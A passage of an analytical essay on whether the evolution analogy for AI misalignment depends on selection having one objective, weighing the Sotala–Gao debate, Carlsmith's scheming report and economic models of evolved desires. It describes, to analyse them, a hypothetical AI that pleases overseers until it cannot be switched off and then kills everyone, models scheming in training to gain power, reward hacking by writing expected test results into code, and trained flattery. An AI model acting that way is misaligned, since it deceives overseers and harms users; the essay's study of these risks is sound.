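- The *possibility version*: a selecting process can produce goals other than its outer objective.
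- The *persistence version*: drives that served the outer objective in training persist after a distribution shift, when they may no longer serve it.
- The *size version*: the human case shows that the divergence will be very large.
- The *best-case version*: if humans didn't internalise even a simple, exact objective, AI models won't internalise a messier one.

One way to test each version is to replace the assumed single objective with several and check whether the conclusion still follows. Since any list of objectives can be turned into one number by adding up the scores, an objective counts as single here only if it is also simple, constant and undivided.

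### The possibility version

The premise of the possibility version is that natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, but humans pursue other things. The conclusion is that a process that favours one thing can produce minds that pursue others.

The conclusion is only about what can happen, so one example establishes it, and that example can involve any number of objectives. Suppose developers reward Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical maze agent for reaching a door in half of the training mazes and for picking up a key in the other half. If every door in training is red and every key lies in a corner, the agent can earn every reward by learning to head for red things and corners. It would then fail at both tasks in new mazes with blue doors and keys in the middle of rooms, so the extra objective would have added a second mismatch without removing the first.

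The number of objectives might still matter indirectly, through how we describe what selection favoured. *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, and Simplicia, who is more hopeful. Doomimir says that humans were optimised "for one thing only". Simplicia replies that if we say a farmer breeds cows for milk and not for fitness, we should also say that nature bred humans to mate, hunt, gather, acquire allies and avoid disease. Humans do pursue most of these things, so on her description, human evolution starts to look like an example of training for something and getting it.

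This redescription shrinks the mismatch but probably doesn't remove it. A list of what selection favoured would presumably include getting enough energy from food, yet people happily drink things sweetened with sucralose, which provides no energy. The list would also include avoiding disease, but people avoided rotten smells long before they knew about germs. Each item can therefore have its own proxy. Making the list detailed enough to include "seek sweet tastes" would remove the mismatch, but the list would then describe human drives instead of what selection favoured, since a taste for sweetness wouldn't have spread if it had never led to nourishment.

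### The persistence version

The persistence version of the argument is that people kept drives such as hunger and lust after conditions changed, so an AI model may also keep the drives it acquired in training after conditions change and those drives no longer lead to what training favoured.

The most detailed dispute about whether the argument requires a single objective took place on LessWrong between Kaj Sotala and Leo Gao. It began with Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), which argues that selection targets particular traits and not fitness. Sotala concludes that we have no reason to expect human minds to aim at fitness, but we do have reason to expect them to aim at the specific things selection favoured, and on the whole they do. For example, selection favoured caring about one's offspring, and many people put a great deal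 of thought into keeping their children alive.

Sotala then argues for the opposite conclusion. Somebody who trains an AI to classify pictures doesn't keep changing what counts as a correct answer, so if the human case is any guide, such an AI should be more likely than humans are to keep doing what it was selected to do. The post's alternative title is *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, though Sotala calls the evidence weak and is wary of reasoning by analogy in general.

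Gao accepted most of the biology and agreed that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand, but denied that the argument depends on it. In Gao's version, humans have kept their old drives rather than suddenly acquiring new ones, but those drives now have different effects on whatever selection used to favour. Gao illustrated this with a hypothetical AI whose goal is always to make tiny metallic squiggles. While humans can switch it off, it keeps them happy so that it can go on making squiggles. Once they can't switch it off, it kills everyone and makes squiggles.

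Gao's example passes the test easily. If training had rewarded the AI for keeping people happy, writing correct code and obeying the law, an AI that wanted squiggles would still have had the same reasons to do all three and to stop doing them.

Sotala answered that people read two claims into the argument from evolution. The weaker claim is that a drive keeps operating even if its consequences no longer match its original purpose, so we have no particular reason to expect a trained AI to keep pursuing the intended goal if the context changes enough. Sotala had no objection to this claim, which is close to the persistence version. The stronger claim, which is the size version, is that humans now do things "completely divorced" from what selection favoured, so we have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become practically unrecognisable.

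According to Sotala, the stronger claim requires that evolution "consistently and predominantly optimize for a single coherent thing". Otherwise, people could write novels and have small families either because humans diverged sharply from the one thing selection favoured, or because selection favoured many things at various times and people still pursue that mixture. If both explanations predict this behaviour equally well, it is not evidence of a sharp divergence.

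Gao replied that the weaker claim "simply is the only and sufficient argument", even for what Soares calls a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Gao's reason is that drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to blink is practically the same as blinking, while more abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. When the facts change, an abstract drive can suddenly lead to completely new behaviour. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people organised worldwide campaigns and eradicated smallpox, without acquiring any new drive. Gao thinks the argument needs only such abstract drives to exist, "and there could be multiple", and that it makes no difference whether training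 has a sole explicit goal or changes its goal many times.

Sotala agreed that this argument doesn't depend on a single objective, but pointed out that it isn't the one made by Soares and Yudkowsky, who both imply that selection optimised humans for one thing. Sotala also questioned whether new behaviour shows new values. People in the distant past who heard of sorcerers destroying a disease forever might wonder why the sorcerers helped other tribes, but they wouldn't find the motive alien. We might well be pleased with an AI that extended its drives to new situations in that way.

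By the end they agreed that the persistence version doesn't need a single objective, but they still disagreed about how much it establishes. Gao is right that abstract drives can produce very different actions, and the squiggle example shows how those actions could be disastrous. But the drive in that example has, by stipulation, nothing to do with human welfare. Disease eradication, the real case, came from drives that most people would be glad to see in an AI. An argument from persistence to disaster also needs a reason to expect bad drives, and the persistence version doesn't include one.

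### AlphaGo's changing tactics

Gao argued that training AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, favours different tactics as its opponents improve, so changing selection is not an important difference between evolution and this kind of training. Sotala objected that AlphaGo's reward is always for winning, and that a Go program would resemble the toxin-making bacteria only if its reward alternated between winning and losing.

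Gao's argument seems stronger here. Making a toxin is one way for a bacterium to reproduce, just as an early invasion is one way for a Go player to win. Training can favour early invasions against weak opponents and then avoiding them against strong ones, a reversal as complete as the one in the bacteria. Sotala compares making the toxin to winning, but it should be compared to the early invasion.

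Another commenter in the same thread called inclusive fitness a misleadingly simple shorthand for whatever traits are becoming more common at the moment. Someone replied that one could equally say the real goal of training is whatever parameter change lowers the loss on the current batch of data, in which case the target changes with every batch. Both processes have many objectives when described in this much detail, and both come closer to having one when described in terms of fitness and loss. Anyone who says that selection keeps changing its target while training doesn't has to either describe selection in more detail than training or point to a real difference in how much the favoured behaviour changes.

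Sotala pointed out that the winner of a game of Go always holds more territory, so training can keep pushing the network towards recognising and seeking such positions. Selection never pushed human minds towards a single explicit goal in this way. Gao replied that successful reproduction also always looks alike, because it always means having a lot of children. That is true, but it may support Sotala's argument more than Gao's, because people can see and count children, and wanting them is one of the more direct human desires.

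Neither of them thought that AlphaGo's constant, simple objective had necessarily given it a simple goal. Gao predicted that AlphaGo has "a bunch of random drives piled up" for different situations on the board, rather than an abstract drive to win that it reasons about. Sotala expected the same, but added that training would still have shaped all of those drives toward winning. If they are right, a process with one objective can produce a player with many drives, so developers may not be able to avoid the human outcome simply by choosing one objective and keeping to it.

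Animal breeding gives another reason for doubt. In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir mentions breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. The criterion was simple and never changed. Simplicia answers that the breeders hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting for, since bullying is an easy way for a hen to lay more than her neighbours. So a constant objective may be easier to get right, but it can also reliably select for the wrong trait.

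### The size version

The size version's conclusion about humans is the boldest, that their behaviour has moved very far from inclusive fitness. On this version, we should therefore expect AI models to move very far from their training objectives. Calling either distance large requires a way to measure it.

Suppose a forager woman has six children, half of whom survive to adulthood, and a woman in a modern city has two, each with a 99 percent chance of surviving. If selection favoured births, the modern woman does two thirds worse. If it favoured keeping each child alive, she does almost twice as well. If it favoured surviving children, she does about a third worse, because she can expect 1.98 where the forager has 3. Without a rule for combining births and survival, we can't say how far behaviour has moved. Inclusive fitness would provide such a rule, but a list such as "mate, hunt, gather,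 acquire allies" doesn't.

The size version therefore needs an objective that is at least formally single, and the same measure must apply before and after the change in conditions. The objective can be complex, and even a forty-page definition would work if people could agree on it.

Sperm donation shows how much the choice of measure matters. The writer gwern, commenting on Sotala's post, argued that men who ignore sperm banks are forfeiting fitness on a huge scale. A man who has two children but could have had 200 has reached 1 percent of that number, which is an enormous shortfall if the measure is the spread of one's genes. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks in the environment where humans evolved, so selection never favoured donating to one. There may be no shortfall at all if we instead measure how well people still do the things that selection favoured.

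Sotala also argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, citing fieldwork among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In a 2022 study, 22 percent of respondents neither had children nor wanted them; the other 78 percent had children or wanted them. Gwern objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. Gao noted that people now have fewer and fewer children, but was willing to bet that even foragers have enough to replace themselves. These replies show a real change in behaviour, but a much smaller one than the missing 99 percent.

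People who agree to measure success by the spread of genes can still disagree about the size of the divergence. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* discusses an essay by Jacob Cannell, who treats the number of copies of human genes as something like evolution's objective and concludes that humans are an enormous success. There were perhaps a few million people before farming, and there are now more than eight billion. Gwern compares each man with the best he could do, while Cannell compares the species with how it might have been expected to do. The size version therefore needs a standard of comparison as well as a single measure.

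One can also judge whether humans maximise fitness by their motives instead of their results. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether readers would give up their enjoyment of everything they see if a true fitness maximiser would do so. He suggests that anyone who refuses check whether they are counting future relatives or simply like seeing things. By this standard, humans are nothing like fitness maximisers. But Soares also mentions the reasonable counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would already have produced it. Human motives may be far from fitness even though the behaviour they produced in ancestral conditions was close to the best available.

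Doomimir expects the gap to become total, because people who could move their minds into computers would have no reason to keep their DNA. The LessWrong writer peralice argues in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026) that this misunderstands what selection favours. An animal could carry several spare copies of its genome in every cell with little burden, but animals generally don't, because selection favours the spread of traits rather than molecules. If so, copying human minds into computers might count as a great success for inheritance. In any case, a divergence that hasn't happened yet can't be part of the evidence from the human case.

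Sotala's claim that the size version requires selection to have favoured a single coherent thing is a little too strong. If selection had favoured twenty things and humans had abandoned all twenty, the divergence would be large however much each thing counted. But people still eat, make friends, fall in love and look after children, so the record is mixed, and the size version does need some way to weigh what humans kept against what they abandoned.

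### The best-case version

Only the best-case version relies on selection's objective being simple. Yudkowsky suggests it in item 16 of *AGI Ruin*. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes the comparison explicit: human values are more complex and fragile than inclusive fitness, so it should be harder to transmit them to an AI. In steps:

1. Selection favoured something simple and exact.
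2. Humans didn't internalise it.
3. A simple, exact objective is easier to internalise than a messy one.
4. What developers train for, or want, is messier.
5. So AI models won't internalise it either.

If selection favoured a changing mixture of things, step 1 is false and the best-case version of the argument no longer holds. The failure in humans would then have happened under messy conditions, and it wouldn't tell us how an easier case would have gone. Many objectives in AI training would instead strengthen the argument at step 4, because the more complicated and conflicting they are, the stronger the contrast with inclusive fitness.

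Soares and Yudkowsky also compare different things at step 4. Yudkowsky writes about a loss function, which training uses to score the AI. Soares writes about human values, which developers would like the AI to have. Developers might use a simple score, such as the number of thumbs-up an answer receives, in the hope of instilling complicated values. An AI that internalised the score perfectly would still lack those values. The best-case version of the argument can therefore be sound for the values and irrelevant to the score, or the reverse.

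Step 3 is doubtful, though I expect most readers would accept it without a second look. An objective can be simple to state but difficult to learn. "Maximise inclusive fitness" is short, but a mind that pursued it would need ideas of genes and relatedness, which no human had until very recently. Conversely, children grasp a good deal of "be kind to people", even though it is hard to define exactly.

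Objectives also differ in how much guidance they give. Simplicia argues in *The Standard Analogy* that if a process measures only which genes become more common, the drives it produces will depend on many accidents of the environment. Developers can provide far more detailed feedback. Natural selection gets roughly one number for a lifetime of choices, such as three surviving children, while a model trained on a thousand-word text gets feedback on every word. Training may therefore provide enough feedback to convey an objective that needs a long description.

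Doomimir replies by supposing that it takes 100 bits of information to specify the goals an AI must have for humanity to survive. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the right goals are one in 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Training a model to act more like a human may supply only a few of those bits, because many different goals would produce the same good behaviour. Simplicia suspects that the target is more forgiving, and that a good approximation to human values might be nearly as good as the exact thing. The 100 bits are only a supposition, so the calculation can't settle which of them is right. But it does show that the outcome depends on how much of the target the feedback conveys, which step 3 leaves out. A complicated target with detailed feedback could be learned more accurately than a simple one with hardly any.

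### The four combinations

Either process could have one objective or several, so there are four combinations. The possibility and persistence versions hold in all four, so the table covers only the size and best-case versions.

| | Training has one objective | Training has several objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Selection had one objective | Size: one can measure the divergence on both sides, though people dispute how large it was in humans. Best-case: no contrast between simple and messy, but one simple objective that humans didn't internalise is some evidence about another. | Size: one can measure it in humans, but for a model only after somebody decides how much each objective counts. Best-case: as strong as it gets, if simple objectives really are easier to internalise. |
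| Selection had several objectives | Size: the human case gives no overall measure to extend to AI. Best-case: fails, and the contrast favours optimism, as Sotala suggests. | Size: no overall measure on either side. Best-case: fails, because a messy case can't show that a simple one would have gone badly. |

Yudkowsky and Soares's statements about evolution belong in the top row, and Sotala's picture of an AI trained for one explicit goal belongs at the bottom left. Current language models belong in the right-hand column. Which row is correct depends on how good an approximation inclusive fitness was for human ancestors. If it was a poor one, the best-case version of the argument fails at its first step. If it was a good one, that step holds, and the main weakness is the assumption that simple objectives are easier to internalise.

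Sotala's optimism in the bottom-left cell also needs the extra assumption that humans kept several goals because selection favoured several things, and that a process favouring one thing would therefore produce one goal. The many drives that both he and Gao expect to find in AlphaGo suggest otherwise.

### Arguments that avoid the question

The number of objectives hardly matters to some writers' positions. Peralice thinks evolution supports only the possibility version of the argument. One reason is that direct evidence should replace a loose comparison. Knowing that most wars have fewer than a million casualties might help someone guess about the next war, but it would be absurd to estimate a particular war's casualties that way while ignoring reports from that war. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same point about AI, since we can now train models and observe what they do in unfamiliar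 conditions.

Peralice adds that evolution shaped genomes, while training shapes the network itself. There may be no feasible genome that makes every adult want one abstract thing, whatever their upbringing. If so, the absence of such people is very weak evidence about what training can put into a network. Both objections would apply even if selection had favoured exactly one thing. The point about direct evidence is strong for conditions that developers can reproduce in a test, but weaker for Gao's squiggle example, where the AI behaves well for as long as people can switch it off.

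In a comment below peralice's essay, the argument doesn't depend on evolution. We can train a complicated system to a low loss without learning how it achieves that loss, so we can't infer much about how it will behave outside training without studying it further. Evolution is one illustration of this, perhaps the main one.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose the training examples are *x* = 1, *y* = 3 and *x* = 2, *y* = 6. The rule *y* = 3*x* fits both perfectly. So does

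*y* = 3*x* + *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)

for any value of *k*, because the added term is zero at both examples. At *x* = 10 the plain rule gives 30. With *k* = 1 the other rule gives 102, and with *k* = −1 it gives −42. The loss is zero in every case.

A third example, *x* = 3, *y* = 9, forces *k* to be zero, but we can replace the added term with *k*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), which is zero at all three examples. With *k* = 1, the prediction at *x* = 10 is now 534. The same is true whether the new example came from the old objective or an additional one. More objectives can rule out more candidates, but they don't leave only one.

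Some behaviours outside training are still more likely than others. Most people would bet on *y* = 3*x*, and training may have a similar bias towards simple functions. Simplicia cites the view that this bias is why neural networks generalise, and mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic (the kind used for hours on a clock) that turned out to have learned a real algorithm for it. Doomimir agrees that the shortest program that did such sums correctly up to some huge number would probably work beyond it too. But he denies that the same will happen with goals, because the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one the developers had in mind. So low loss alone doesn't determine behaviour outside training, and the two disagree about how much the bias towards simplicity narrows the possibilities.

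Jeremy Gillen, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book attack an argument that isn't in it. On his reading, the book uses evolution, along with examples from AI, to support the modest claim that the link between what a system is trained on and what it ends up preferring is complicated and not well understood. This claim implies only that fools shouldn't attempt alignment. The book's much stronger conclusion needs the further premises that some of the complications are hard to notice or fix, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected at length, corrected itself or built new AIs.

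On Gillen's reading, the evolutionary part of the book hardly depends on the number of objectives, since a link can be complicated whether it starts from one objective or ten. The argument then depends mostly on the premises about noticing and fixing problems, which the human case doesn't establish. One critic replied that very few readers would take the book this way, because it doesn't carefully separate a single training run from the whole process of developing an AI. That may be a fair complaint about the writing, but it doesn't settle whether the argument Gillen describes is a good one.

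## Why do humans not aim at fitness, and does the number of objectives explain it?

If a bridge fell down because its steel had rusted, that is no reason to worry about a wooden bridge. In the same way, the natural selection argument carries over to AI models only if whatever kept humans from aiming at fitness is also present in training. There are at least five candidate causes, and several may have worked together:

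- When human drives formed, no animal could think about fitness.
- Working out what fitness requires is costly and error-prone, so built-in drives often did better.
- A genome specifies a brain only indirectly, so it may have no way to specify an abstract goal.
- Anything that matched fitness in ancestral conditions spread as well as a desire for fitness would have.
- What selection favoured changed over time, and parts of it conflicted.

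Only changing or conflicting selection involves more than one objective. One can check this by asking whether each of the other causes would still have worked if selection had favoured a single thing, in the same way, throughout human ancestry.

### Animals that couldn't think about fitness

The squirrel's urge to hoard nuts arose before any squirrel could plan for winter, and it is a crude substitute for a plan. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention studies in which squirrels lost more than 70 percent of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where they had put them. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent, although a beaver that wanted a watertight dam would repair those too.

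Human ancestors likewise had to eat before they understood nutrition. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an appetite for nutrition itself would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowing which sights and tastes go with healthy food, and for connecting that knowledge to hunger. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing pleasure response took much less.

None of this requires several objectives. If selection had favored squirrels only for surviving the winter, and every winter had been the same, the first squirrels still couldn't have thought about winter, and the urge to hoard would have spread anyway.

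But ignorance probably isn't the only reason humans don't aim at fitness. People could want grandchildren, and count them, long before they had the concept of a gene. A desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would track fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does. Yet many people who would enjoy two grandchildren would be dismayed by a hundred.

### Why built-in tastes can do better than reasoning

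The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people value anything apart from successful descendants. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as a piece of food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and it is the only thing selection scores. The animal estimates its chance of success with the food and without it. It may also like the food for its own sake, and it eats if

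liking + estimated chance with food − estimated chance without food > 0

If the estimates are perfect, an animal does best by caring only about success. Otherwise, some liking or dislike for the act itself almost always improves its choices.

Suppose an animal underestimates the risk of famine. It always believes its chance of success without the food is 0.65, but the true chance is 0.50 (both numbers are invented).

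| | Food in the open | Food guarded by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if it eats (believed and true) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Believed chance if it doesn't eat | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| True chance if it doesn't eat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better choice | Eat | Leave it |

An animal that cared only about success would leave the food in both cases, which is a mistake when the food is in the open. If it also has a liking for food worth 0.15, it makes the right choice in both cases. It eats the food in the open, because it values eating at 0.75 and leaving at 0.65, and it leaves the guarded food, because it values eating that at only 0.60. If famines later stop, its estimate of 0.65 for leaving becomes accurate, and the same liking makes it eat the food in the open when it should leave it.

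An animal needs to like something for its own sake only if it doesn't understand what that thing leads to. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship.

Learning from experience which choices lead to more offspring works badly, as *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) shows with an example. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, or picks at random after a tie. A wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A tie also has probability 4/9, and half of the ties go to A. So the individual commits to A with probability 2/3 and makes the wrong choice a third of the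 time.

An individual born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. Leaving aside the offspring from the trials, it averages 5/3 offspring, while a learner averages 14/9. This advantage of about 7 percent per generation is enough for individuals born preferring A to double in number relative to learners in about ten generations.

These models explain why fitness isn't the only thing people want, but they don't fully explain why people want it so little. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still values success. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) uses a related model to show that the best set of desires for a poorly informed individual can consist of a desire for offspring plus a separate taste for each kind of action. For example, people can't inspect each other's immune systems, but mates with compatible ones appear to smell good. Rayo and Robson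 add that one could describe the same desires purely in terms of actions and circumstances, without mentioning offspring. So the models don't settle whether the mixture should include a desire for offspring.

All three models have one criterion of success, which never changes. They produce a mixture of desires anyway.

### From genes to desires

Genes affect what an adult wants only by affecting how the brain grows. Mutations can easily make a sex drive stronger or weaker, but it is much harder for them to produce a person born knowing that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2 percent of the time, or that the chance varies with age and health. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same comparison for food. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. Building in knowledge of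 vitamin A and all its effects in the body would require a search through a vastly larger set of possible brains.

They also roughly estimate how much information is involved. People seem to be born with some basic grammar, which a couple of dozen pages could describe. A summary of what we know about nutrition would take thousands of pages, and would probably still guide people's eating less well than their tastes do.

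As peralice argues, there may be no feasible genome that produces abstract goals, because upbringing shapes them too. Selection can't favour a goal that no genome produces, however many objectives selection has.

### Anything that matched fitness

Suppose some human ancestors wanted sweetness and others wanted energy. As long as the sweet foods they could find also had the most energy, both groups ate the same things and had the same number of children. Selection acts on the number of children, so it couldn't favour either desire. It also couldn't favour a third group that wanted to spread its genes and ate sweet fruit for that reason.

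When several desires lead to the same actions, selecting for one also selects for the others. Nothing else made natural selection favour a desire for fitness over other desires that led to the same actions in the environments where humans evolved.

Selection can separate two desires that lead to different actions, but only if they do so often enough to affect who survives. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an animal's instincts as an internal stand-in for selection pressures that sometimes fails, as when the animal eats a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. If half of all sweet fruit had been poisonous, a simple craving for sweetness would not have lasted. Sucralose would have separated a desire for sweetness from a desire for energy, but it didn't exist when these desires evolved.

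A single objective is enough for this too. But on its own it only makes a mismatch possible, because a desire for fitness would also have matched fitness. Something else had to make hunger and lust more likely to arise than a desire to spread one's genes. Ignorance, unreliable reasoning and the indirectness of the genome could all have done that. If none of them applied to an AI model, training could still produce a proxy, but the human case would give much less reason to expect one.

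### How much did changing selection add?

Sotala suggests that selection favoured many things at various times and that people still pursue the mixture. This explanation does require several objectives, and it may well explain some human drives. But if what selection favoured had never changed, the other causes would still have kept humans from aiming at fitness.

Steady conditions would even have made built-in drives more useful. Samuelson and Swinkels note that if the chances of success never varied, selection could solve the problem trivially by making the right action pleasant. In Robson and Robalino's account, individuals need to decide for themselves because local conditions change too fast for selection to build in the best response. If a herd moves to a new valley, a hunter who wants meat can follow it, but one with a fixed urge to visit the old valley goes hungry. So fast change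 favours broader goals, with the means left to the individual. Slow change is more likely to leave people with drives that suited their ancestors better.

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, selection for a single objective can produce inner conflict, so people's inner conflicts need not mean that selection had conflicting objectives. People may have good evidence that today's hunt is dangerous, but they have much worse evidence that food will stay plentiful, since famine can follow many good years. It is therefore useful for caution to outweigh appetite when they decide whether to hunt, and for appetite to outweigh caution when a steak is already on the table. A moderate liking for steak, combined with discomfort at leaving one uneaten, has this effect. The same combination also leads people to avoid restaurants because they don't trust themselves inside, or to go in and regret it.

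### Which causes apply to a language model?

Unlike a squirrel, a language model can describe its own training objective. By the time reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has usually given the model concepts such as "reward" and "honesty". In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI models might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) estimates that such concepts take up very little of a model. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1 percent of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model.

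Turning a concept into a goal may take even less, since the goal might only need to refer to a concept the model already has. A 50-bit label can pick out one concept from a thousand trillion. Carlsmith treats these figures as rough, but they suggest that models mostly don't face the problem squirrels had.

Having the concept doesn't guarantee having the goal, as the example of grandchildren shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training often rewarded flattery and so gave recent models something like a basic urge to flatter users, which does harm when a user is at risk of psychosis. Those models could presumably have explained why flattering such a person is a bad idea. Other behaviour looks more like pursuit of the score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results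 directly into their code.

The advantage of built-in drives over reasoning partly carries over to AI training. A model that aimed for a high score would have to work out, in each conversation, what the grader would prefer. Training has scored a huge number of earlier attempts, so a habit shaped by those scores may be more reliable than the model's guess, just as an inherited preference was more reliable than two trials. Research on simpler artificial agents supports this by showing that an agent with limited computing power can do better at its designer's task if the designer gives it a reward that differs from the designer's own goal.

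However, the reasoning may take little computing. Carlsmith considers a model that can take 10,000 steps in sequence and needs ten of them, or 0.1 percent of its computing, to get from some distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. Such a small amount might have no effect on which goals training produces.

The genome's indirect influence on the brain has almost no parallel in AI training, because gradient descent adjusts the network itself. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice says that the comparable task for developers would be to give an AI the right goals only by choosing the network's layout and training settings, which nobody is trying to do. A commenter there suggests that human learning within one lifetime is a closer comparison, with the brain's reward circuits as the outer objective and a person's values as the result.

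Changing or conflicting selection pressures have a counterpart in AI training only where the developers' own objectives change or conflict. But training, just like natural selection, can't separate a goal from whatever matches it, however much the model can represent. Two goals that lead to the same answers on every training task get the same score, as with doors and red things in the maze example, even if the model knows which goal the developers intended.

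Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in training and a human rates the answers. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast two goals the model might learn, being helpful and getting the human to say it is helpful. If the two goals lead to the same answer every time, the ratings don't favour either. If they lead to different answers ten times, and the human prefers the more pleasing answer each time, the ratings favour the wrong goal. If the human instead spots the flattery and marks it down, the ratings rule out crude flattery, but not the goal of pleasing a human who sometimes checks.

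A richer set of concepts can even make the problem worse. A model with concepts of raters, tests and developers can represent the intended goal, but it can also represent many other goals that lead to the same answers in training. Which one it learns would depend on other tendencies of training, such as any bias towards simple goals or goals close to what the model already does.

### Selecting brains instead of genomes

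Carlsmith describes a thought experiment that removes most of the differences between humans and language models. Imagine first that technology stays at its present level and that natural selection acts on humans for a vastly longer time. Carlsmith asks which kind of people would become most common:

- people who value inclusive fitness, or something like it, for its own sake;
- people who value a close correlate, such as having as many children as possible;
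- people with some other long-term goal who pursue fitness because it will give their values more power later.

Genomes and human culture complicate this version, so Carlsmith then supposes that selection acts directly on whole brains that already have all the concepts needed to represent each goal. Ideally, selection would have worked this way from the start, so that human values formed under those conditions. Neither ignorance nor the indirectness of the genome could then explain a failure to aim at fitness.

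People already care about things close to fitness, such as their children and the future of their family line, which favours the first outcome. A small change to their brains might be enough. Carlsmith finds it easier to imagine humans valuing something quite close to fitness if selection had worked this way.

But a small change could just as well lead to the second outcome. Somebody who wanted as many children as possible would do very well, and selection would favour a desire for inclusive fitness over a desire for children only where the two led to different choices. Suppose a woman could give up one child of her own so that her full sister could have five more. By Hamilton's rule, helping is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 of her own children, and she gives up only 1. A woman who valued inclusive fitness would therefore help, and one who wanted only her own children would refuse. If such choices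 were rare, both kinds of people could remain common.

The third outcome is more likely because many long-term goals, such as spreading a religion or keeping a language alive, would give someone a reason to have a large family. Carlsmith compares this to restaurants. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of a house, the nearest is probably Chinese. Likewise, the smallest change that makes a brain pursue fitness may be one that gives it some other long-term goal. The comparison is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood. Similarly, these goals may all require the same difficult change, from caring about the near future to caring about the distant future.

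People who pursue fitness only as a means might also stop treating it as only a means. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away. All the while, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. The altruist might well come to love bricks and lose interest in the original cause. Similarly, selection acting directly on brains might turn parents who had children for the sake of a religion into parents who simply wanted children.

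Carlsmith isn't sure which outcome is most likely. The second seems the safest guess as long as choices like the sisters' are rare, since it requires neither an exact concept of fitness nor a plan for the distant future. But all three kinds of people could have equally large families for a very long time, and during that time selection wouldn't favor one kind over another, even though the thought experiment has a single, unchanging criterion.

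## Does a plural training objective weaken the argument?

If a single criterion failed to separate different goals, as in Carlsmith's thought experiment, a developer could add more criteria. Several critics think training for many things at once would turn out better than the natural selection argument predicts. One reason is that humans seem to have kept much of what selection favoured in them.

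### Did humans keep their goals?

Contraception is the usual evidence that humans didn't evolve to value genetic fitness itself. Sotala replies in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that a desire for sex could never have been enough to pass on genes, because a baby soon dies if nobody looks after it. People also want to have children and protect them, and contraception hasn't removed those desires.

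The number of children people want has always depended on their circumstances. A family that moves camp on foot can carry only a few infants. Sotala cites anthropological work reporting that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that the Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family three children. Farming families tend to be larger because children can soon help with the work.

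A single set of desires could produce both patterns. Suppose a couple has another child whenever the pleasure of having one plus the value of its work exceeds the burden of raising it. Let the pleasure be 5 and the burden 7, in arbitrary units. On a farm, where the child's work is worth 4, the total is 9 and they have the child. In a foraging band or a modern city, where its work is worth almost nothing, the total is about 5 and they don't.

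Sotala mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that growing wealth is returning modern people to foragers' habits. If so, evolved desires have always produced small families in such conditions. But foragers probably replaced themselves, as Gao expected, while many rich countries now don't. The old pattern of weighing trade-offs may have survived, but it now produces a result that would previously have been selected against.

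Social status may be a better example of a goal that survived. Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that people recognise and pursue status even though its markers differ greatly between cultures. Some people spend decades pursuing it through careers their ancestors could not have imagined. Others seek a good reputation on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face, so they can't simply be responding to admiring looks.

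Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction. A man who learns that a woman is infertile usually finds her no less attractive, so he seems to want the visible signs of fertility, whereas people who want status seem to want status itself. Tyre claims only that evolution can sometimes make an abstract concept into a goal that people pursue with all their intelligence. After criticism, Tyre clarified that this does not show that evolution instilled a desire for inclusive fitness, or that alignment is easy.

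Tyre also raised the possibility that the success is an illusion. We may be using "status" to mean whatever people turned out to pursue, in which case they could hardly have failed to pursue it. One commenter noted that grooming is a marker of status in some primates, but learning this doesn't make anyone want to be groomed. So people pursue specifically human status, and nobody has defined that precisely enough, independently of what people do, to check whether they really pursue it.

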